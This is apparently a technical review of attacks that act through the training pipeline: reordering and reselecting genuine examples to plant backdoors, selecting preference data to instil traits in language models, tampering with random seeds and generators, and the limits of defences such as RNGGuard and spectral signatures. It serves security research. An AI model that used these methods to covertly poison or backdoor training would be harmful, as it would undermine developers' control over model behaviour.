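Most language-model runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the influence of the last examples. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order clearly beat a random one. With a conventional schedule that cut the rate to 1/300 of its peak, most of the advantage disappeared, because the best text arrived when the updates were smallest. They raised the average benchmark score by 1.64 per cent over standard training by combining the sorted order, a gentler reduction in the learning rate and averaging of the last few checkpoints.

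The learning-rate schedule can reverse which data order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that introduced a fixed amount of specialised text, mostly mathematics, at different times near the end of training. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, mixing the mathematics in early gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but the reverse was true when the rate stayed constant. An attacker who can reorder the data but doesn't know the learning-rate schedule might therefore choose an order that improves the model.

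An attacker who does know the schedule could work out where valuable text would have the least effect. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find the best position for it. The developer runs the finished model on its old training batches and plots the loss by training step. The loss is lowest on the batches the model has retained best. In tests with 610-million-parameter models, placing high-quality text at the lowest point of this curve gave the best validation loss. The optimiser's settings largely determine the shape of the curve, so someone who can read the training configuration could predict it before the run. They could then move the best text to a high point while still including every document exactly once.

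Chance affects fine-tuning more when the dataset is small. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) describes 100 translation models, fine-tuned on ten subsets of the data with ten shuffles of each. With 100 or 500 examples per subset, the shuffle alone caused large differences in translation quality. Runs this short also take little compute to repeat, so an attacker with a copy of the model and the data could try many orders in advance and supply the one that produces the worst model.

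## Backdoors made from genuine examples

An attacker who can repeat some genuine examples and leave others out has more influence than one who can only reorder them. Unlike reordering, this kind of batch replacement changes the sum of the gradients at the starting parameters, so lowering the learning rate doesn't remove the bias.

The two earlier examples, with losses ½(*w* − 1)² and ½(*w* + 1)², have a best shared value of *w* = 0. If the sampler serves the +1 example three times as often as the other, SGD moves *w* towards 0.5. By varying the proportions, the attacker can steer *w* to any value between −1 and 1, but not to 2, because beyond 1 both examples push it back. A backdoor made this way therefore needs genuine examples that can be combined to push the model in the direction that triggered examples would.

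### Imitating a malicious batch

In ordinary backdoor poisoning, the model trains on images that carry the trigger and a false label. Shumailov and colleagues observed that the update uses only the average gradient of a batch, and that two batches with entirely different contents can have similar average gradients. They used this to build two attacks. Batch-order poisoning changes the model's answer for one chosen input, while batch-order backdooring changes it for any input that contains the trigger. The names are slightly misleading, since both attacks depend more on which images the model receives than on their order.

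To plant a backdoor, the attacker privately adds the trigger to some training images, gives them the target label and computes the gradient they would produce. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of genuine, correctly labelled images, computes the gradient of each, and serves the batch that comes closest. The triggered images never reach the model. Written as an objective, the search is

$$\min_{X_i \subset X}\; \big\| \nabla_\theta \hat L(\hat X, \theta_k) - \nabla_\theta \hat L(X_i, \theta_k) \big\|^2,$$

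where *X* is the genuine dataset, $X_i$ is a candidate batch from it, $\hat X$ is the triggered batch and $\theta_k$ are the current parameters (the surrogate's, in a blackbox attack).

Shumailov and colleagues trained four image classifiers normally for ten epochs, then fed them batches chosen to make them assign a false label to one random image. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 assigned the false label after only three to five batches, MobileNet after about 10, and VGG-16 after about 50. The models lost at most 10 per cent of their accuracy after 95 such batches.

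### Whether a match exists

The method needs genuine gradients that vary in the right directions. Shumailov and colleagues require the covariance matrix of the gradients, which records how their entries vary together, to be non-singular. This means that the gradients must vary at least a little in every direction.

The paper illustrates the problem with a two-parameter model. Suppose every genuine gradient has the form (*x*, 2*x*), where *x* is a random number, and the attacker wants (1, 1). These gradients all lie on a line that does not pass through the target, so more sampling can't produce a match. The paper gives the smallest distance as 0.5, at *x* = 0.5, which is correct if distance means the sum of the absolute errors in the two coordinates. By straight-line distance, the closest point is at *x* = 0.6, about 0.45 away.

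Real networks don't meet the condition either. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so their gradients can vary in fewer than 50,000 independent directions. VGG-16, the model in the main backdoor experiment, has about 15 million parameters in its usual CIFAR-10 form. The covariance matrix of the gradients over the training set is therefore always singular, and there are many gradients that no selection of genuine images can reproduce. The attack can work only because an approximate match in a few important directions is enough.

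An attacker may have to sample many batches to find even an approximate match. Suppose the gradients of genuine batches vary along one direction, are normally distributed, and must come within a tenth of a standard deviation of the target. For a 95 per cent chance of success, the attacker needs about 36 random batches if the target is at the mean, 275 if it is two standard deviations away, and 3,300 if it is three away.

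The number of batches needed grows much faster when one batch has to match in several directions at once. With ten independent directions and the target at the mean in each, the attacker needs about 290 billion batches. The paper's formula gives 64 for the same case because it requires only that each direction is matched by some batch, which can be a different batch each time. The best of 300 candidates is therefore likely to be a rough imitation. Shumailov and colleagues found that rough imitations still taught the model the behaviour over several batches. A plausible explanation is that the errors vary in direction between batches and partly cancel, while the intended push accumulates.

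They also expect the attack to become more effective as datasets grow. A larger dataset contains closer matches, but 300 random batches drawn from it are hardly more likely to include one. An attacker would benefit from the extra data only by searching longer or more cleverly.

### Results with two image triggers

The main experiment used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and two triggers, each affecting 30 per cent of the image. One is a flag-like pattern across the whole picture, and the other is nine white lines over the top part. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that the model assigned to the target class. An unattacked model assigns about 10 per cent of them to that class, because one image in ten belongs to it. The ± figures are standard deviations across target classes.

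| | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Altered data | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Flag, whitebox | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, blackbox | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Nine lines, whitebox | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| Nine lines, blackbox | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

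The paper's introduction compares 91 per cent for the whitebox attacker with 68 per cent for the blackbox attacker, but these figures come from different batch sizes. At batch size 32 the blackbox figure is 56 per cent, and its average over the three sizes is about 58. The blackbox attacker also had a better surrogate here, a ResNet-18 at least as capable as the target, rather than the LeNet-5 used for reordering CIFAR-10.

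The wide spreads mean that success depended heavily on the target class. With an average of 68 per cent and a standard deviation of 19, an attack could work nearly always for one class and less than half the time for another, so an attacker who needs one specific wrong answer can't rely on the average. The spreads are also too wide to draw conclusions from the blackbox result being highest at batch size 128.

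The attack is more dependable when the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one. After the blackbox attack with the flag, the model misclassified 78 to 81 per cent of triggered images, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The unattacked models misclassified 27 to 31 per cent. A threat model should therefore list "any wrong answer on triggered inputs" separately from "the attacker's chosen answer".

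A trigger needs more than size to work. The nine lines affect as much of the image as the flag, but the blackbox attacker gained only six or seven points over chance with them. The flag may work better because genuine photographs contain patterns with similar gradients, though the experiment doesn't test this. A trigger covering 30 per cent of the image is also hard to hide from a person. The road-sign sticker in *BadNets* was small enough to pass as vandalism, and a few altered pixels can go unnoticed. Large triggers therefore matter most for automated services that accept uploaded images without human review.

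Ordinary testing would not have exposed the flag backdoor, because accuracy on clean images stayed within about two points of the unattacked model's at every batch size. Altering the data instead lowered that accuracy by six points at batch size 32.

Shumailov and colleagues also tried a text trigger of 50 commas on AG News. At batch size 32, the target label appeared 69 per cent of the time in the whitebox setting and 58 per cent in the blackbox setting, compared with 16 per cent without an attack. The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points, which a careful team might notice. At batch size 128 it practically failed, and the target label appeared 5 per cent (whitebox) and 3 per cent (blackbox) of the time. The classifier averaged its word representations and passed the result through two layers, so these results are a poor guide to how a modern language model would respond.

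### What the paper leaves unclear

The paper's description of its attack batches is ambiguous. Each batch of *B* examples combines *B* − *V* "natural data points" with *V* "adversarially-chosen data points", and the symbol for the latter is used elsewhere in the paper for poisoned data. If those *V* images carried the trigger, the experiment would be ordinary poisoning. They are more likely to be genuine images chosen for their gradients, because the objective allows only images from the dataset and the paper states that the attack never injects adversarial data or labels. In that case, up to 30 per cent of each attack batch was ordinary random images.

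The number of attack batches is also uncertain. The results table's caption describes ten epochs of normal training followed by 10 attack batches. The main text describes up to 20 attack batches in each of the ten epochs and then 80 more, but an appendix gives 90 instead of 80. The total could be 10, up to 280 or up to 290, all of which are small. At batch size 32, 280 batches contain 8,960 images, less than 2 per cent of the half-million the model processes in ten epochs.

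The version that Shumailov and colleagues published at NeurIPS has the same figures and ambiguities, but it links to the code, which a reader could use to resolve the ambiguities. All of the figures come from the original research group, so a team that plans to rely on them should look for an independent replication or run one.

The objective also doesn't require each image to appear exactly once per epoch, so this counts as batch replacement. A patient attacker could probably follow that rule in the batches mixed into normal training by choosing only images the model hasn't yet seen in that epoch. Unless training stops partway through an epoch, the final run of attack batches is harder to disguise, because it uses a few thousand images and omits the rest.

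### Crafted data that imitates a gradient

Other researchers have asked how much harm an attacker can do by choosing data to produce a given gradient. They started from distributed training, in which several machines compute gradients and an attacker who controls one of them can send a false gradient. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, in certain systems where participants train personalised models together, data poisoning can achieve anything that false gradients can. The proof assumes the attacker can invent data, so it does not extend to an attacker limited to a fixed pool of genuine examples.

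In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested an attack on neural networks in which the attacker reads the model at every step, works out a harmful gradient, and crafts images whose gradients come as close to it as possible. When crafted images made up 1 per cent of the data and the model trained with plain SGD, three of four runs diverged. Most poisoning attackers can't respond to each update as this one did, but a whitebox attacker in the data pipeline can.

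Two of their other results suggest that genuine data would be less powerful. The attack weakened as they restricted the images, first to valid pixel values and then to near-copies of real photographs. An attacker who can use only real photographs is restricted even further. The attack also slowed training with Adam but couldn't stop it. An unattacked model reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1 per cent at epoch 4. One version of the attack, with 20 per cent crafted images, delayed the peak to epoch 34 and lowered it to 61.2 per cent. Large language models are usually trained with Adam or its relatives.

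A third study, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), trained language models from scratch to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. The researchers poisoned less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens, and performance on standard benchmarks didn't fall. This makes it more plausible that pretraining can instil a hidden behaviour without showing the model an example of it. But the researchers made the poisoned text for the purpose, so the result does not establish that an attacker could find suitable text already in the corpus. Also, 0.005 per cent of a trillion-token corpus would still be 50 million tokens.

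### Selecting a behaviour from ordinary preference data

The closest later work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026), uses only existing examples. It introduces logit-linear selection, a way of selecting a subset of a dataset so that a language model trained on that subset acquires a chosen behaviour. The paper applies the method to preference data, in which each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

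The attacker first describes the behaviour in a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "always answer in Spanish". A scoring model then measures how much that instruction strengthens each existing preference:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p, s]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p, s]} - \log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p]}$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *s* the instruction, $r^+$ the preferred response and $r^-$ the rejected one. If the model assigns the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one without the instruction and six times the probability with it, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains on them without the instruction.

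The explanation rests on an approximate regularity in language models called log-linearity:

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

The functions ψ and φ turn text into lists of roughly 10,000 numbers. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Adding an instruction amounts to moving the model in a particular direction, and each training pair has a small component along that direction, even if its subject is unrelated to the instruction. Suppose each selected pair contributes 0.05 in the target direction and about 1, with a random sign, in any other direction. A hundred pairs add up to 5 in the target direction and typically about 10 in any other. With 25,000 pairs, the totals are 1,250 and about 158, so the target direction dominates even though it can't be seen in any single pair.

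*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the experiments and an accompanying theorem. The theorem states that, under the log-linear approximation and some further assumptions, training a model on the selected pairs shifts its preferences in a way that correlates with the shift the instruction would cause. It does not guarantee that the model will follow the instruction.

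The team scored the preference pairs in Tulu 2.5, an open dataset for training helpful assistants, and kept the top tenth. The target behaviours were mentioning a particular animal, answering in another language and adopting the persona of an evil ruler. The team removed pairs that mentioned the chosen animal and used only English examples for the language test. The trained models still showed the behaviours. When asked about household budgeting, one model compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. The language test is the most convincing because no English example openly teaches a model to answer in Spanish.

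The selected data also worked on models other than the one that scored it. Syla and Li (2026), in their lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, attribute this to similarities in how different models represent prompts and responses. A blackbox attacker can therefore use a public model as the surrogate and finish selecting the data before training starts.

A separate team, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), confirmed the basic effect in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a model with about a billion parameters to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, intended to induce either sycophancy or hostility to humans. They then trained five models on the selected pairs. Four of these were unrelated to the scoring model and had up to 8 billion parameters. The target trait became stronger than in the original models and in models trained on randomly chosen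 pairs. Scoring requires four probabilities per pair, or about three million in total. At around 500 tokens each, computing them would take a single modern GPU a few hours.

Hu and colleagues also developed a way to detect such selections. It searches for the system prompt that best accounts for the training data, then has a language model judge what behaviour that prompt would produce. For almost all the models, at least one of three searches pointed clearly to the hidden trait, while searches on randomly chosen data almost never did. To catch a pipeline attacker, a defender would have to run the search on the examples that reached the model, since the full stored dataset also contains the other 715,000 pairs.

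### What this means for large models

The preference experiments strengthen the case that an attacker can change a language model's behaviour by selecting genuine examples. They provide much less support for the backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues. The three behaviours in the original experiments and the two that Hu and colleagues chose all appear without a trigger, so a tester looking for them could find them in ordinary use. The scoring method could be used with an instruction that applies only when a trigger is present, but these experiments didn't include one.

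The preference attacks also interfere with more of the training data. They discarded 90 to 97 per cent of the dataset, whereas the image backdoor used a small number of chosen batches among otherwise normal data. If the pipeline had to fill a normal-length epoch from 25,000 pairs out of 740,000, each pair would appear about 30 times. An attacker who controlled a precomputed index file, a sampler or a stream feeder could arrange this, but one who controlled only a cache that must eventually deliver every example could not. These experiments don't test how much of the effect would remain if the attacker merely served the high-scoring pairs more often or saved them for the end.

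The evidence also comes from preference training, which usually takes place late in a model's development and uses far less data than pretraining. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on ordinary supervised examples, because these are less varied and already push the model towards some other behaviour. Hostile selection now belongs in the threat model of any team that fine-tunes a language model on preference data, even if the attacker can't see the model. For pretraining, and for triggered backdoors in large models, the threat is still a plausible extension of results on smaller systems.

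## Attacks through seeds and random number generators

The attackers in the data-ordering experiments run their own code in the pipeline and pick each batch. An attacker can also influence training through the random numbers the pipeline uses. Most of these come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. A given generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed.

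### How a seed fixes a run

A toy generator shows how a seed determines the order of examples. It takes a seed from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, then repeats these steps on each result. Seed 7 gives 6, 1, 8 and so on. To shuffle examples A, B, C and D, the sampler divides each number by the count of examples left and uses the remainder to pick one, counting from zero. Dividing 6 by 4 leaves 2, which picks C. Dividing 1 by 3 leaves 1, which picks B from the remaining A, B and D. The full order is C, B, A, D. Seed 8 gives the order D, B, C, A.

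Augmentation code also uses random numbers to place crops, and the framework uses them to set the model's initial weights. Dropout, a common way to stop a network memorising its data, uses them to decide which units to switch off at each step. One seed can determine all of these choices. For example, TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.set_random_seed* seeds Python, NumPy and the training framework in a single call, which makes almost any program written with the Keras library fully deterministic. Other programs use several generators with separate seeds, so a threat model needs an entry for each.

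### Predicting a seed and setting one

An attacker who can predict the seed can compute the data order, the crops and the initial weights before training starts, but needs some other access to change anything. For example, the order-only attack on the digit classifier required both knowing the starting weights and controlling the first examples.

An attacker who can set the seed has limited control over the order of the training examples. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, fewer than the number of ways to order 21 examples, so the attacker can't simply pick a seed that sorts the dataset by loss. They have to try many seeds and keep the one that gives the most harmful order.

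An attacker who picks the best of ten million seeds to put hard examples in the first batch of 512 would raise the batch's average loss by about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for an attacker who can fill the batch from the hardest tenth of the data. Setting the seed is therefore a weak attack on the data order of a large dataset. It could matter more when a team fine-tunes on a few hundred examples, because the shuffle alone can then change the result considerably.

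An attacker who replaces the generator has much more power. The malicious generator could return numbers that make the shuffle produce an order the attacker chose in advance, without any change to the sampler's code. But a malicious generator inside the training process can usually also read the model and change other code. A threat model should limit this attacker to choosing random numbers only if the generator runs in isolation from training.

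### Default seeds in the main frameworks

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how machine-learning software generates random numbers. The table gives its findings for the main frameworks and for NumPy, a widely used numerical library.

| Software | Default generator | Source of the default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | MT19937 on the CPU, Philox on the GPU | The operating system's randomness; the clock on 32-bit Windows |
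| TensorFlow | Philox | The operating system's randomness |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | TensorFlow's generator | A random number from 1 to 1 billion |
| Keras | That of the underlying framework | The fixed string "global_seed" |
| JAX | ThreeFry | The user must supply it |
| NumPy | PCG64 | The operating system's randomness |

The Keras entry needs checking because the library's documentation page, *SeedGenerator class*, describes an internal global generator that supplies seeds when the user gives none, and doesn't mention a fixed string. A team that relies on this default should look at its installed version.

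JAX's rule makes runs easy to reproduce, but it leaves the user responsible for choosing a seed that is hard to guess. People often choose memorable numbers, so an attacker would probably start with 42 and 1337, which both appear in Keras's examples. The risk is less obvious in TensorFlow, which combines a global seed with a separate seed for each operation. If the programmer sets only the operation's seed, TensorFlow uses a default global seed, and anyone who can read the code could reproduce that operation's random numbers.

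The survey's table omits a default that affects the data order. When several processes train one model, PyTorch's DistributedSampler divides the shuffled dataset among them. Every process has to compute the same permutation, so they all need the same seed, which is 0 by default according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*. An older version of the code computed the permutation from only the epoch number and the dataset size. With the default seed, anyone who knows these two values and the software version can work out the order.

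The training code must also call `set_epoch` before each epoch. Otherwise, according to PyTorch's documentation, every epoch uses the same data order. Someone can therefore keep the same order for the whole run by deleting that one line.

### Searching for a seed taken from the clock

Prabhu and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow Federated, a library for training one model across many devices that keep their own data. The server adds random noise to the combined updates to protect the participants' privacy. It takes the seed for this noise from its clock and increases the seed in a predictable way each round. Suppose a malicious participant can narrow the server's start time to a 10-second window, and the clock counts in microseconds. The number of possible seeds is

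$$\frac{10\ \text{s}}{10^{-6}\ \text{s}} = 10^7 \approx 2^{23.3},$$

or about 23 bits. The participant can try them all offline, subtract the noise and estimate the updates it was meant to hide.

This example concerns privacy, but the same search would work on a shuffle seeded from the clock. A storage operator could compare the order produced by each candidate seed with the requests it receives. With ten million candidate seeds and ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, about eight wrong seeds would match the first request by chance, but the first two requests together would almost certainly identify the right one. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch took 0.01 milliseconds to shuffle 1,000 items. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, one processor core could compute all ten million orders in about 36 hours. Trying every seed from 1 to 1 billion would take 100 cores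 the same time.

A seed from the operating system's randomness prevents this search, but none of the default generators in the table is cryptographically secure. Prabhu and colleagues cite attacks that recover MT19937's internal state from its outputs and so let an attacker predict the rest. The attack would be harder for a storage operator, who could observe only the shuffle and would have to infer those outputs from it.

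### Seed source, dependency or framework

Prabhu and colleagues sort attacks on randomness by target. In each case, the attacker can exploit an existing weakness or tamper with the software.

The first target is the seed source. Seeds are weak when they are constants, clock times, drawn from a narrow range or carelessly chosen by users. An attacker could also tamper with the call that fetches randomness from the operating system. The survey lists lower accuracy, loss of privacy and unfair results as possible harms, but not backdoors.

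The second target is a library the framework depends on. A malicious copy of NumPy, for instance, could replace both the seed and the generator. Prabhu and colleagues add backdoors and false claims of robustness to the harms this could cause. The third target is the framework itself. An attacker who compromises it can also change the functions that use the random numbers. Prabhu and colleagues consider this the most powerful of the three attacks but also the least covert.

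### What randomness tests miss

The best-known experiment on tampered randomness attacked certification, not training. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input won't change a finished model's answer. It adds random noise to an image thousands of times and counts how often each answer comes up. If *p* is a cautious estimate of how often the most common answer appears, the certified radius (the size of change that the certificate covers) is

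$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here σ is the spread of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The formula is valid only if the noise follows a normal distribution.

NumPy's generator produces 64 bits at a time, and one of them determines whether a noise value is positive or negative. Dahiya and colleagues altered the code to change this bit in some outputs. In the most extreme version, every noise value was positive, and the certified radius was up to 81 times too large.

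That figure is the maximum for a single image. Among images that kept the same predicted class, the radius more than doubled for 18 per cent and shrank for 24 per cent. Very large ratios are easiest to produce when the true radius is close to zero. Raising *p* from 0.51 to 0.98, for example, multiplies the radius by about 82.

The paper's abstract reports the 81-fold error alongside the claim that the attack passes the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, but the two results come from different settings. With a million bits of output, the 81-fold version failed NIST's simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, in all 1,000 trials. The two versions that were hard to detect with fewer than about 100,000 bits overstated the radius by factors of at most 18 and 6.

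A short calculation shows why the amount of data matters. The 18-fold version makes every fifth negative value positive, so the sign bit is 1 in 40 per cent of outputs instead of 50. The test divides the difference between the numbers of zeros and ones by the square root of the number of bits *n*. The expected result is

$$2\sqrt{n}\times\frac{0.1}{64},$$

and the test rejects a generator whose result is above about 2.58 or below −2.58. For a million bits, the expected result is 3.1, so the generator should pass about 29 per cent of the time. It actually passed 299 of 1,000 trials. With 100,000 bits it should pass about 94 per cent of the time. NIST's recommended minimum for this test is 100 bits, which is less than two of the generator's outputs, and at that length even the 81-fold version would pass almost as often as a sound generator.

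Tests on the finished noise values caught some attacks that were hard to detect in the raw bits. With 5,000 values, a standard test for a normal distribution clearly detected the 18-fold version but missed the 6-fold one. Dahiya and colleagues found that no single test reliably detected all their attacks, and recommended using several tests on about 100,000 values.

One of their results could mislead PyTorch users. MT19937, PyTorch's CPU generator, failed nearly all the NIST tests, including the one that compares the number of ones and zeros. Its output is predictable but normally contains about as many ones as zeros, so the failures probably came from how the experiment extracted the bits. For example, padding 32-bit outputs to 64 bits with zeros would produce this result.

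Larger samples make a biased generator easier to detect, but they don't help against an attacker who knows or has chosen the seed of a sound generator, because the output has the right statistics even though the attacker can predict all of it. Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warned in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and reject the use of its tests for assessing cryptographic generators. Dahiya and colleagues nevertheless describe PCG64 as a NIST-certified, cryptographically secure generator, while Prabhu and colleagues classify NumPy's generators as cryptographically insecure.

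A harmful data order can also look random. If a sampler serves examples from highest to lowest loss, their index numbers usually show no pattern, because an example's position in the dataset has little to do with its difficulty. A defender would have to compare the order with the losses to find the pattern.

### Choosing the crops and the dropped units

Two other attacks exploit random choices made after the sampler has picked an example. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) modifies AugMix, an augmentation method that blends an image with randomly transformed copies of itself. The malicious version uses gradient descent to set the blending proportions, which are normally drawn at random, so that the batch's gradient resembles that of a batch with a trigger and false labels. The backdoor made from genuine batches uses the same idea but searches through 300 random candidates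 instead.

Rance and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier normally for ten epochs and then gave it ten malicious batches of 128 images. The model assigned 95.8 per cent of triggered images to the target class, compared with 10.6 per cent without the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.8 to 79.1 per cent. The labels stayed correct, and the genuine AugMix could have produced every image.

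The attacker needs to control the augmentation code and have access to the examples and their labels, but doesn't need access to the model. The code also has to keep information between calls and train a surrogate. In the experiment, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which an outsider might not be able to arrange. Setting a seed would not be enough, because the code uses the surrogate's gradients to choose the proportions. A careful reader of the source code could spot this, and the 200 optimisation steps per batch take noticeable time.

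Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, tested an attacker who can choose only which units dropout switches off. The attacker must switch off the usual number of them and leave the other values as they would normally be. Switching off the most active units reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 82.8 to 10.5 per cent, about the level of random guessing. This attack needs access to the dropout layer's inputs but not to the labels.

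An attacker who also has the labels can do damage that is harder to notice. In the attacker's best of five runs on CIFAR-100, the share of images the model labelled "apple" that were apples fell from 81.7 to 47.1 per cent. Checking only overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because it was 61.2 per cent, compared with an average of 60.9 without the attack.

Yuan and colleagues carried out these attacks by replacing the dropout layer, and left attacks that tamper only with the generator to future work. An ordinary generator receives no information about which units are most active, so it couldn't select units on that basis. The paper also tests a simpler attack that always switches off the first half of each batch, which a tampered generator might manage without that information. This lowered accuracy by only about three points. Many large language models don't use dropout in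 pretraining, so the attack wouldn't apply to them.

### RNGGuard and its limits

Prabhu and colleagues built a defence called RNGGuard and tested it on PyTorch. RNGGuard first searches the framework's source code for every function that depends on a core random function, such as the one that produces permutations. The user then imports RNGGuard at the start of the training script, and RNGGuard replaces the core functions in memory with its own versions.

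In static mode, RNGGuard supplies a generator seeded by the operating system whenever a call doesn't specify one. It also enforces a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. Dynamic mode tests samples of 100 random values during training and warns if they deviate too far from the expected distribution. One epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. Training with privacy noise took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds in dynamic mode. Testing only every tenth sequence and letting training continue during the tests cut the dynamic mode time to 108 seconds.

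In one experiment, an attacker changed the function that sets the initial weights so that it drew from the wrong distribution. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct behaviour. But its warning threshold produces a false alarm in about one test in 100, and by a rough calculation, the 18-fold attack of Dahiya and colleagues would trigger a warning in only slightly more than 10% of tests this small. A defender should therefore track how often warnings occur instead of relying on any single one.

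RNGGuard's design leaves several gaps for data order:

- A malicious sampler can request a proper random permutation, ignore it and serve the examples by loss. The generator is sound and its output passes the tests. RNGGuard also doesn't check what a cache, stream feeder or prefetch queue does to the order afterwards.
- A test of how often each value occurs can't detect a bad permutation, because every complete permutation contains each index exactly once.
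- Static mode supplies a generator only if the call doesn't already have one. PyTorch's DistributedSampler passes its own, so its default seed of 0 would remain. Giving each process a different random seed would be worse, since their shares of the data would overlap and leave some examples out.
- The prototype replaces PyTorch's functions, so it would miss an augmentation library that uses NumPy's generator. Malicious code in the same Python process could also replace the functions again after RNGGuard has loaded.

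A fresh random seed also makes a run harder to check later unless the team records it.

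## Why checks on the data miss these attacks

Teams usually defend training by looking for bad examples or their effects on the model. An attacker who controls only how data is delivered doesn't need bad examples, so most of these checks find nothing. A log of what reached the model is more useful, but an attack can look the same in the log as the effects of a cache, a curriculum or a bug.

### What each check inspects

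A hash of the stored dataset shows whether anyone has changed the files since the team recorded the hash. It stays the same whether training uses the examples in random order, sorts them by loss, or uses half of them twice and skips the rest.

Outlier and label filters remove examples that look unusual or seem mislabelled. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most training-time defences are largely ineffective when poisoned examples look statistically normal. In a data-ordering attack, the examples are normal, so any that a filter removes will be rare or difficult ones that the model could have learned from.

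Some filters monitor training. BaDLoss, from *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), compares each example's loss over time with the losses of a few examples known to be clean. It discards examples whose losses follow a different pattern, and the team then retrains from scratch. If the team retrains through the same compromised pipeline, the attacker can repeat the attack with the remaining examples. If the team happens to use a clean pipeline, the model recovers, and the team may wrongly credit the filter.

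Two well-known defences examine the values that a trained network computes internally for each example. In the method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed, the defender collects these values as a vector $R(x_i)$ for every example with a given label. The defender then subtracts the average vector $\bar R$, finds the direction *v* in which the vectors vary most, and gives each example the score

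$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This works if a small corrupted group lies far from the genuine examples. If the corrupted fraction is ε and the variance within each group is at most σ² in any direction, the paper's guarantee requires the group averages to be at least σ√(6/ε) apart, or about 11σ when ε is 5 per cent. In tests on CIFAR-10, the method often removed every corrupted image, and retraining then eliminated the backdoor almost completely.

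Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies data but does not train the model. Their algorithm removes the highest-scoring examples from each class, up to a fraction 1.5ε, where ε is the fraction of corruption to guard against. It does this even when every example is genuine and there is no corrupted group to find. A team that guarded against 5 per cent corruption would discard 375 genuine images from the 5,000 in each CIFAR-10 class, and the compromised sampler would still be in place.

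Activation Clustering is based on a similar idea. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that a poisoned model gives genuine and triggered images the same label for different reasons, so their activations in the last hidden layer form separate clusters. The method splits each class into two clusters and checks how distinct they are. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the algorithm produces two clusters even from clean data. Detection therefore depends entirely on judging how distinct the clusters are.

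*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a test of Activation Clustering on models that nobody had attacked but in which some patterns still worked as triggers. The method could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained triggered ones, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious. It would face a bigger problem in a data-ordering attack, because the training set contains no triggered images to separate.

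### Looking for the trigger in the model

Trigger reconstruction examines the finished model, so in principle it could find a backdoor however the attacker planted it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) introduced a widely studied version. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that, when applied to other images, makes the model assign them to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so that class should need an unusually small change.

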